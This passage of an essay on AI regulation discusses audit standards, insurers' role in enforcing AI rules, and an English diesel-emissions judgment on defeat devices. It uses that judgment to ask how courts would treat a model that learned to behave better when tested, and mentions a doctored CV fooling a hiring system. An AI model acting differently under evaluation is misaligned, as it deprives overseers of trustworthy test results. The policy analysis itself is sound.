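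The law should be selective about which standards it accepts, for example by recognising only those that cover attacks on models and require adaptive testing. Brundage and colleagues also recommend letting auditors choose their own measures, treating an audit as out of date once its main assumptions no longer hold, and creating a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These checks cost money, and *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* warns that making providers prove their compliance could keep smaller companies out of the market. That is a good reason to reserve the most demanding audits for the most dangerous systems.

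Saparning considers insurance the most powerful way to enforce AI rules, because an insurer can refuse to cover a company that doesn't meet its conditions. But insurers usually set prices from past losses, which poorly predict losses from attackers who adapt, and one new attack method could hit many of their customers at once. Some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. An insurer that excluded attacks on AI would have no reason to check a company's defences against them.

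Insurers can still be useful without an exact price. They can limit payouts and require particular safeguards, as the bank's executive did by capping cheques. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to allow the exclusions, and to require explicit cover for AI risks when they buy from frontier companies.

Proving a claim can be harder than arranging the insurance. The High Court's *Pan-NOx Diesel Emissions Group Litigation* (2026) summarises an English judgment on claims by about 1.6 million people against Mercedes-Benz, Ford and other manufacturers. The court ruled that a defeat device must be intended to make the emissions controls work differently when they detect a test, so showing that they worked less well outside the test was not enough. The claimants lost on most of their main allegations, but the court found against some devices in Mercedes and Peugeot-Citroën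 cars.

The ruling concerns car emissions law, not AI. If courts took the same approach to AI, though, they might excuse a company whose model had learned, without anyone intending it, to behave better when tested. Legislators could avoid this by adopting strict liability, under which a claimant doesn't have to prove intent or carelessness. California's case against OpenAI, still undecided, relies on more general law. Even under strict liability, victims would need to discover that an attack had harmed them, and an honest applicant who lost an interview to somebody with a doctored CV would probably never find out.
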